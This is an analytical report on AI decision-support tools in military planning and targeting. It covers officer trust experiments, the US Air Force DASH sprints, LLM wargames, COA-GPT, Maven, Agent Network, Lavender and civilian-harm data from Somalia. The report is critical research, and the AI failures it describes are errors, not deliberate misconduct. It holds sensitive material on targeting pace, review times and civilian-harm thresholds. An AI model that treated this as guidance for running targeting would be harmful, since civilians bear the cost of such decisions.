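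They also had good reasons to ignore the labels. A ten-minute briefing had covered the limits of AI target recognition, and Dobos and colleagues note that participants knew the labels could be wrong. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The labels were wrong half the time, so this was the right response. But the same people might have dismissed labels that were right 95 percent of the time just as readily, which would have been a serious mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use software that is right 80 percent of the time.

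### What officers say they trust

Other researchers have asked officers about AI without giving them any advice to accept or reject. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it. Nine features of the scenarios varied at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, who regulated it and how many civilians died, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature affected trust.

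Civilian deaths had the largest effect. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest (zero to two). The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between people and machines. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by which other countries used it.

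Lushenko presents these as attitudes to AI in strategic decision-making, but the scenarios describe an army using the technology for purposes such as strikes, protection and gathering intelligence. He argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites researchers who doubt this to repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. Before giving their rating, the officers also learned how many civilians had died, whereas an officer who has to approve a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the same software.

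Asking people whether they trust AI is a poor substitute for observing how they use it. One of Lushenko's officers wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but might still approve the fortieth nomination of the morning without opening the images. In the West Point data, participants' attitudes to AI did not predict whether they would follow its wrong advice.

Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also surveyed US military cadets for a 2024 article, *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*. Kahn and colleagues cite it as evidence that military people can trust AI in theory and still hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' own study had similar attitudes. They were more excited about AI than the comparison group but much less likely to think it more accurate than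 people. These surveys make it unlikely that future American officers are naive enthusiasts, but even sceptical officers may act as enthusiasts would when they have only twenty seconds to decide.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm any single explanation of their results, but some of the differences would be expected to push the results in the directions observed.

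The order in which people see advice and form a judgment probably matters. At West Point, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so following the AI when it disagreed meant admitting a mistake, which should reduce over-reliance. In a headquarters the recommendation usually comes first, and the officer may never form an independent view. The Israeli experiment is closer to this, because participants received the intelligence and then judged the strike.

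The tasks also differed in how much people could see for themselves. The Australians were watching a person reach for an object, and they trusted their eyes, sometimes wrongly. But nobody can tell whether a building is an ammunition store by looking at its roof. Laboratory evidence indicates that automation bias depends on how hard a machine's output is to verify, so the Australian result is a poor guide to work in which the evidence consists of intelligence reports.

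People seem to be more demanding when the stakes are high. Israeli personnel held back most when the strike threatened many civilians, and American officers reduced their trust most for the same reason. In the aircraft test, which had no comparable consequences, some people did follow bad advice. Officers may not be equally careful with everything an AI-DSS produces, since a wrong stock figure or a badly chosen convoy route looks harmless on the screen. None of these experiments tested logistics or the drafting of plans, where a staff may check least because no single decision seems to put lives at risk.

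The instructions also differed. The Australians had heard that the labels could be wrong and then saw wrong ones, whereas half of the advisers in the aircraft test were described as extensively tested. Staff may use the same software differently if their headquarters introduces it with a sales presentation rather than a demonstration of its failures.

Time pressure was mild throughout. Participants in the aircraft test had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, but they had no other task. Some of the Australians complained that the clips felt slow. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think this lack of urgency may have reduced reliance on the labels. In the 1993 laboratory experiment, complacency appeared when participants handled several tasks at once, as staff officers do.

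### What a short experiment cannot test

All these participants were new to the software they used. The median cadet finished the aircraft survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20, including a questionnaire. In the 1993 experiment, people's monitoring clearly declined only after about 20 minutes with a system of constant reliability, and most of the military participants finished within that time.

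The two experiments with known error rates also used machines that weren't worth relying on. The American adviser and the Australian labels were both right about half the time, no better than chance. As in the older laboratory studies, the reason is that experiments are too short to include many errors by a reliable system. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an experiment with ten trials has only about one chance in ten of including an error. An officer who reviews 40 nominations a day would meet a wrong one every two and a half days on average. To see how that officer handles 30 wrong nominations, a researcher would have to follow about 3,000 reviews, or 75 days of work.

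Participants who notice frequent failures will stop relying on the machine, as many of the Australians said they did. Telling them that it has passed extensive tests does not solve the problem, because reading this on a screen does not have the same effect as using a machine that has been right every day for three months.

Those three months could make officers better at overruling the tool where it is weak, or they might lead officers to stop opening the images. Lushenko cites research which found that high initial trust in AI declines as users encounter its errors. That finding may not apply to a very reliable system, because users would see few errors. The Israeli personnel's aversion could be a first reaction that fades with use, or a settled professional standard.

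A longer study would have to follow the same staff officers for months on a system they use every day. The software could record which sources they opened before each approval and for how long. The researchers would also need to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary work, with the system's advice right in some and wrong in others. They could then measure how much bad advice the officers accepted and how much good advice they rejected, in the first week and again in the twentieth.

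## Exercises and wargames with AI planning tools

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with whole crews in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round in Las Vegas, companies and military programmers write tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a screen. Crews then use the tools in a simulated battle. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each of the first three rounds tested software for one of them.

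### The DASH series

DASH 1, in April 2025, dealt with what the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". This means working out what a force can do, is allowed to do and should do about something it has found, such as a target to attack or a unit to resupply. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that crews decided seven times faster on average with the software. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with about the same error rate. However, crews worked unaided first and then did a similar scenario with the tools, so practice may explain some of the gain.

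DASH 2, in July 2025, tested "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon for a target. One task may need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them, and finding them all takes time. The software gave battle managers a ranked list. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that it produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, with similar accuracy.

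Other accounts give different speeds. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts that at 400 times faster per plan. The smaller figure may include the time a person took to read the list and choose, but none of these accounts explains the difference.

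General Claude also said that some of the machine's plans were not viable. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. This mistake is harder to notice than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission, because the operator has to know both how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is.

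In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

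In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One company's program recommended actions against a target, another's matched weapons to those actions, and a third company's built the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain. Ohlund told DefenseScoop only about "initial trends" on speed because the analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

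Each program's accuracy matters more when programs run in a chain. If the three programs are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes that nobody corrects, the final plan is right only about 73 percent of the time. The operators at MASH looked for such mistakes as expert evaluators, but the Air Force has not published how many they found.

Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that the July 2026 round again tested recommended actions and courses of action. The scenarios included mid-battle changes to the rules of engagement. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the experiment told Henley that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's attention, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

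| Round | Decision tested | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about something a force has found | Seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | Under 10 seconds | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
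| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and courses of action | No figure | No figure |

### How fair was the comparison?

The DASH 3 result compares the best tool with typical people. Seven teams took part, and picking the highest of seven scores makes the software look better than it is. If all seven tools were equally likely to produce a viable plan, at 80 percent, and assessors scored 30 plans from each, the top score would on average be about 90 percent through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but it would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The accounts also do not define "viable" or state whether the assessors knew which plans came from a machine.

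Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews usually work on classified networks with real performance data, but in the experiment they had unclassified approximations.

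The software was new to the problem too, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, somebody would have to do that work with reports that arrive late and contradict each other. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

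The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure therefore does not show that the software would detect a bank of cloud by itself, the kind of thing it had missed in DASH 2.

In DASH 2, developers had watched the crews work before designing their tools, and they often sat beside the battle managers during test runs. Some ran through the simulation themselves while airmen coached them. This is a sensible way to build software, but it meant the developers fitted their tools to the kind of problem the Air Force then used to test them. The scores may therefore not carry over to a different enemy or part of the world.

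Human crews have limits too, because war also takes them outside their training and no battle manager knows every weapon of every service. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A tool that suggests the satellite is useful to him because he would not have thought of it, but for the same reason he is poorly placed to notice if the satellite cannot do the job.

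The 97 percent figure measures the machine's recommendations, not the decisions of people using them. Operators who rejected all of the bad plans would raise the combined result above 97 percent, but operators who rejected good plans out of suspicion would lose much of the advantage. No published result from any DASH round shows how often operators accepted a bad plan.

### Choosing among thousands of options

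Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At that pace, an operator would have about three minutes to review 300 options for each problem, or 0.6 seconds per option. Nobody can read that fast, so the operator depends on how the options are ranked.

At the same error rate, 30 times more options means 30 times more wrong ones. This may not matter if the wrong ones are randomly distributed. Suppose 70 percent of the options are valid and an operator reads the top five. The chance that all five are wrong is about one in 400, and a competent operator will probably find a valid one.

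The errors in DASH 2 were systematic. For one company, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90, so at least two-thirds of its mistakes had the same cause. If a program ignores cloud, it will repeatedly propose infrared weapons, and it may rank them highest because they are close and quick to use. The operator then sees five options that seem to support each other but all fail for the same reason.

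Many of the 300 options will also be near-copies, such as the same missile from a different aircraft. Army planners expect courses of action to differ significantly, because comparing them is supposed to show what the commander would gain and give up with each. A list with the best air strike, the best way to jam the target and the case for waiting would help more than 300 versions of the air strike. Including the assumption most likely to ruin each option, such as "needs clear sky", would help further.

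There is still a good argument for generating thousands of options. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for tankers and jamming. The software can store the alternatives and offer one if a tanker turns back. The operator does not have to read them all in advance, but someone has to check the replacement in the little time that remains.

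Some in the Air Force expect machines to do more of the sorting. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund says that with a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations, prioritizes and sequences them, and the person makes some final decisions. By the usual definition, a person who approves every action is still in the loop, but in this arrangement that person does not help decide which actions to consider.

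### Language models in staff wargames

The DASH tools produced short plans for fast decisions. At the US Army War College, staffs used a language model to think through slower, vaguer problems. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two games in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the 18 July game, officers on a course for theatre army staffs planned a campaign in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier games. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources, and the team built on it for half an hour before anyone noticed. Even then, one member answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

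Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number one hears. A bad plan from a forceful colonel might have had the same effect, and because no second team worked from a human draft, we cannot tell from the game whether the machine was worse. The team eventually found the flaw, but the episode suggests that a staff should list its available ships, fuel and troops before it asks for a plan, so that it has something to compare the plan with.

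In the game of 1 July, Army strategists in their basic course wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about things nobody has given them as input, and so will not lead a group to new ideas.

That is a lot to infer from one omission. Both the model and the students missed Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether anyone asked the model what the group had overlooked. There was also some evidence against deference, since the students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal.

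GPT-4o is also an old model. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* lists calculation and geographic reasoning among Donovan's weaknesses, and newer systems may not share them. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, faculty panels later gave four newer commercial models the college's oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them. A better model would probably have noticed the shortage of resources. But passing an examination does not show how a staff will respond when the model is wrong, and a team may defer more readily to a system that has passed.

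A wargame at another Army school, the Command and General Staff College, went much better. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers used a language model to play through a Pacific campaign plan against enemy responses. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that they completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed one or two. On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply officers had missed. Officers using the model found 40 percent more risks and alternative branches than those working by hand.

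The college gave the model the full scenario, the relevant doctrine and tables of missile hit probabilities, and gave the officers two hours of training in how to question and overrule it. The officers corrected it repeatedly. For example, it underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, so they made the enemy more lethal. Earlier versions without this preparation had lost track of the scenario or favoured the American side.

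The organisers and some of the students wrote the account, so it is not an independent assessment. They also do not report how many of the extra risks were real. The officers usually checked each turn in a huddle of 60 to 90 seconds, but the model's answers were 800 to 1,200 words long, which take most people three to five minutes to read. The huddle was too short for a full check, though some officers may have read the answer beforehand. The article also claims that the nine turns were equivalent to 900, because the model ran hundreds of random variations within each. Those variations all use the same missile tables, so running more would not reveal a mistake in the tables.

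The two schools' results are compatible because the two groups used the model differently. The War College team started from a plan the model generated, whereas the staff college officers spent three days writing their own plans before using the model to test them. As a result, the staff college officers knew their plans well enough to challenge the model's output.

### How COA-GPT makes and scores a plan

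Companies in the DASH series have not published how their tools work. COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army's research laboratory, is easier to examine because Goecks and Waytowich (2024) set out its instructions and scoring.

The user enters the mission, a description of the terrain, the type and position of every unit on both sides and, optionally, a map image. In the test, the mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The software adds short extracts from Army doctrine, such as the forms of attack and defence, and sends everything to a language model, in this case a version of GPT-4.

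The model returns several plans. Each has a name, a short explanation of why it should work and one order for each friendly unit. A plan can only order a unit to move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The program draws the plan on a map, the user types a comment, and the model writes a new version. The first version takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes.

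Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or each retreat over a bridge. They generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times.

COA-GPT's plans made from text alone, without human feedback, scored higher on average than the earlier AI methods, although one of those methods had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Human feedback raised the scores further, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because COA-GPT gave its orders once, at the start, while the expert and the other methods could adjust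 theirs throughout the battle.

The scoring partly hides those losses. A plan that gets ten units across, destroys twelve enemy units and loses eight of its own scores 140, the same as a plan that gets eight across, destroys eight and loses two. Few commanders would think them equal. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against relying too much on numbers, and recalls that the US military measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2 percent of American commanders had considered the body count an effective measure. Researchers need some score to compare methods, but a staff that used this one to choose plans would be accepting a judgement it had not made about the value of its own soldiers' lives.

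The test was also easier than a battle. The software had the location of every enemy unit, and the enemy kept to fixed positions and a single patrol route. The game plays out nearly the same way each time, so the 50 runs amount to little more than a sample of five plans.

Goecks and Waytowich wrote the human comments beforehand and used the same ones every time, so the comments did not test anyone's ability to find a flaw. One was an instruction to send only the scout to a particular bridge and divide most of the other units between the two enemy artillery positions, which is already a good part of a plan. The higher score shows that the model could follow tactical advice, but some of the credit belongs to the person who came up with the advice.

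### Whether growing trust is good news

Operators in the DASH series came to trust the tools more as they used them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first, but told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on. In DASH 2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Laboratory studies found that explanations can raise confidence whether the advice is right or wrong, so confidence alone is a poor measure of success.

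Nguyen had to finish the plans herself, which required her to think about them. A more accurate tool would leave less to finish and fewer errors to observe. At 97 percent accuracy, a crew that took one plan for each of 20 problems would get a bad one less than once per session on average, so even two weeks would give few chances to see whether anyone catches a bad plan.

The Air Force may already have some of the data needed to count how many bad options crews accepted in DASH 2 and how many good ones they passed over. Its human performance researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, and assessors judged which recommendations were valid. If the software also recorded which option each operator chose, those choices could be compared with the assessors' judgments.

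## AI decision support in current wars

Assessors can decide after an exercise which of the software's recommendations were valid, but doing so after a strike in a war can require an investigation, and armed forces publish few of these. Most public information about AI decision support systems in current wars comes from officials who promote them and from journalists and monitoring groups who look for harm.

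### Maven's growth

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests and Palantir took over, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain, and at times below 10 percent, according to a summary of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* on the news site Bot Mutiny (*Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that by 2024 Maven reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Newer models are probably more accurate.

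Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the output of such models with many other sources. XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tested it in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. The number of users then rose quickly.

| Date | Reported reach |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | First experiment, in one Army corps |
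| May 2024 | Contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands |
| 2025 | 20,000 active users |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 users |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users |

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports the 2024 contract. The head of the agency that analyses US satellite imagery gave the 2025 figure. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, for the two latest figures. These officials may have counted users differently. The totals also do not show how many people work on targets, since a user may be a supply planner who opens a map once a week.

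In March 2026 a Pentagon memo made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This consolidation may remove a check, since an officer who had to consult separate systems might have noticed when two of them disagreed.

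### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven is that 20 people in XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSET's researchers had more direct access to Maven than to any other AI decision support system, so they were well placed to see how the corps used it.

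The comparison covers the Army's targeting cycle for artillery and missiles, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call significantly less complex than the air tasking cycle. Only the 2003 headquarters was fighting a war, and its staff had to cope with an enemy, lost communications and maps that showed units in the wrong places. Much else changed in the 19 years between, including image quality and military network speed, and some of the saving would have come without AI. For instance, sending fire orders directly from one program to another removes a clerk's job whether or not AI found the target.

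A full count of the labour would include the engineers who maintain the software and the people elsewhere who prepare its data. But the difference is a hundredfold, so Maven probably saved a lot of work even with them included.

The figure does not reveal whether the 20 made more mistakes than the 2,000.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites and 1,500 air defence targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), says Maven supported almost all of the strikes.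 "Supported" could mean that the software found a previously unknown target, or that someone used it to look up the nearest aircraft.

According to Klare, commanders can ask Maven for a list of targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. For each target, the software identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon. A person then decides whether to act on the proposal. After a strike, the software can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes, though this helps only if the reports are accurate.

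Some of these functions date from late 2024, when Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies in its place.

Defense One (2026) argued that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them. It cited the strike on a girls' school in Minab, although officials attributed that strike to human error, not new technology. Oliverio (2026) reports that critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

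The published total of 13,000 targets in 38 days does not show whether staff checked each target carefully. It averages about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, as in the earlier invented example, 342 checks take 114 staff hours, enough work for about 14 officers on eight-hour days. Central Command, which ran the campaign, could easily have found that many. Staffs had also had years before the war to study many fixed sites in Iran.

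But the pace on the busiest days was higher than the average, and the first days of an air campaign are usually the busiest. Officers also have to examine the nominations they reject, which the total doesn't include. Extra officers don't create more time to review a launcher that is about to move. At the campaign's pace, officers could therefore have reviewed most targets carefully and some hardly at all.

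At the conference where Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, responded differently to the same figure, asking whether US supply chains could sustain such a rate for months or years. He said the department was good at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its logistics data. That matches what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found about ammunition, trucks and crews.

### An agent that proposes targets unasked

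In June 2026 the Pentagon launched another tool, Agent Network, with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says that the tool does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

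This means the software, rather than the user, starts the process. A Maven user who asks for missile batteries within 50 kilometres has formed a question and can judge whether the answer fits it. An officer who receives an unrequested option has to work out why the software raised it as well as whether it is any good. The "seconds" also cover only the time to produce an option. If checking an option takes 20 minutes and the tool offers a new one every 30 seconds, it will produce 40 in the time it takes to check one.

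Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* gives several grounds for doubt about these tools. The former software executive Vishal Sikka argues that language models must fail on tasks that need more computation than the model can perform for each word it produces. That limit applies to a single step, but an agent can take many steps and run other programs, so the argument is weak evidence of what a whole system can do. A defence official outside the programme raised a more practical worry, telling the magazine that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing, but its announcement gives no results.

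### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel's two best-known systems are the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which published interviews with six intelligence officers in April 2024. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found about one in ten to be wrong, and that the army then authorised wide use of the system.

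The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a directive can require an independent examination while an officer on a busy shift spends 20 seconds on it. But they contradict each other on whether the software scores people, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. The Brennan Center says media investigations found that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate targets that AI had recommended.

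The 20-second checks are better evidence of how little time the army allowed than of automation bias, though many writers treat them as a clear case of it. Checking 37,000 people for 20 minutes each would have taken about 12,300 hours, which 100 officers could have worked through in 15 or 16 eight-hour days. This is a low estimate, since some identifications would need far longer than 20 minutes, but a large army that wanted slower reviews could have made time for them. The experiment in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from a machine is consistent with this, because its participants had no queue of names and no order to hurry.

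Later reporting focused more on the limits commanders set for civilian harm. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, far more than was usual in earlier wars. People interviewed by +972 had described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for one on a senior commander. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its forces followed the law.

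Under a limit of 20, strikes could kill a great many civilians even if the software never misidentified anyone. Commanders also decide how high a score has to be before someone counts as a militant. In an invented example, a cut-off of 90 marks 10,000 people, of whom 5 percent are civilians. Lowering it to 70 adds 20,000 people whose identification is less certain, of whom 20 percent are civilians. The number of civilians on the list rises from 500 to 4,500 without any change to the software. Training analysts to distrust the machine would do little to change either the limit or the cut-off.

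Users of Ukraine's Delta make more of the judgements themselves. Delta is mainly a shared live map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops, and Ukraine has added software that recognises vehicles in the video. A map of detected vehicles is more like the information aids that did less harm in laboratory studies than like a ranked list of people to strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still group Delta with the Gospel and Lavender, because all three gather intelligence from many sources to support targeting.

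### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

In November 2026 Airwars tried to measure whether AI had changed the harm to civilians. Shabibi compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven's software reached the air base at Baledogle. Somalia suited the software fairly well because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The counts below are Airwars' figures as reported by Bot Mutiny, except for the third row, which is derived from the first two.

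| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. The increase in deaths per strike is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with so few incidents, a rise to one in five could be chance.

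Airwars builds its counts from official statements, local and international news, photographs, video and social media. It rates a claim of civilian harm "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and US action nearby was likely or confirmed (The Intercept, *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, 2020). The official record would not support any comparison, because by early 2020 US Africa Command had admitted two civilian deaths in Somalia in more than a decade.

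Some of the strikes may not have been American. Sterman (2024), in *An alleged Turkish strike in Somalia emphasizes the challenge of tracking strikes*, found that the United States had acknowledged only 15 of the 47 possible US strikes that Airwars recorded in 2023, and that many of the others were based on Somali references to unnamed "international partners". That problem seems smaller in the earlier years. The Intercept counts 47 US airstrikes in 2018 and 63 in 2019, or 110 of the 153, before adding the ground raids that Airwars also tracks.

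A policy change is a stronger rival explanation than miscounting. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that "the burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically, and that the change led to strikes that would not have happened before. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

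Looser rules alone would probably produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the data. The analysis cannot separate the effect of looser rules from that of Maven, as Shabibi acknowledges. The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so Airwars had to compare periods instead of strikes with and without AI. Dividing the "before" period at March 2017 would be a partial test, because Maven could not have caused any rise between then and December.

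Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, although some had promised it would. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of the company's current message. The Somalia figures do not support Palantir's claim, but they also do not show that Maven increased harm.

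One case in Shabibi's article may be more instructive than the totals. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who lost an arm in the attack, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the mistake was about who was in it, and the faster detection left people less reason to wait and find out.

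### Can lawful strikes do more harm when targets are plentiful?

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany think the main danger of an AI-DSS would remain even if it made no errors. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of moral or practical restraint and often because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would find more than 18,000 a year. A shortage of targets then no longer limits the campaign, and the force's attacks move closer to the most that the law allows.

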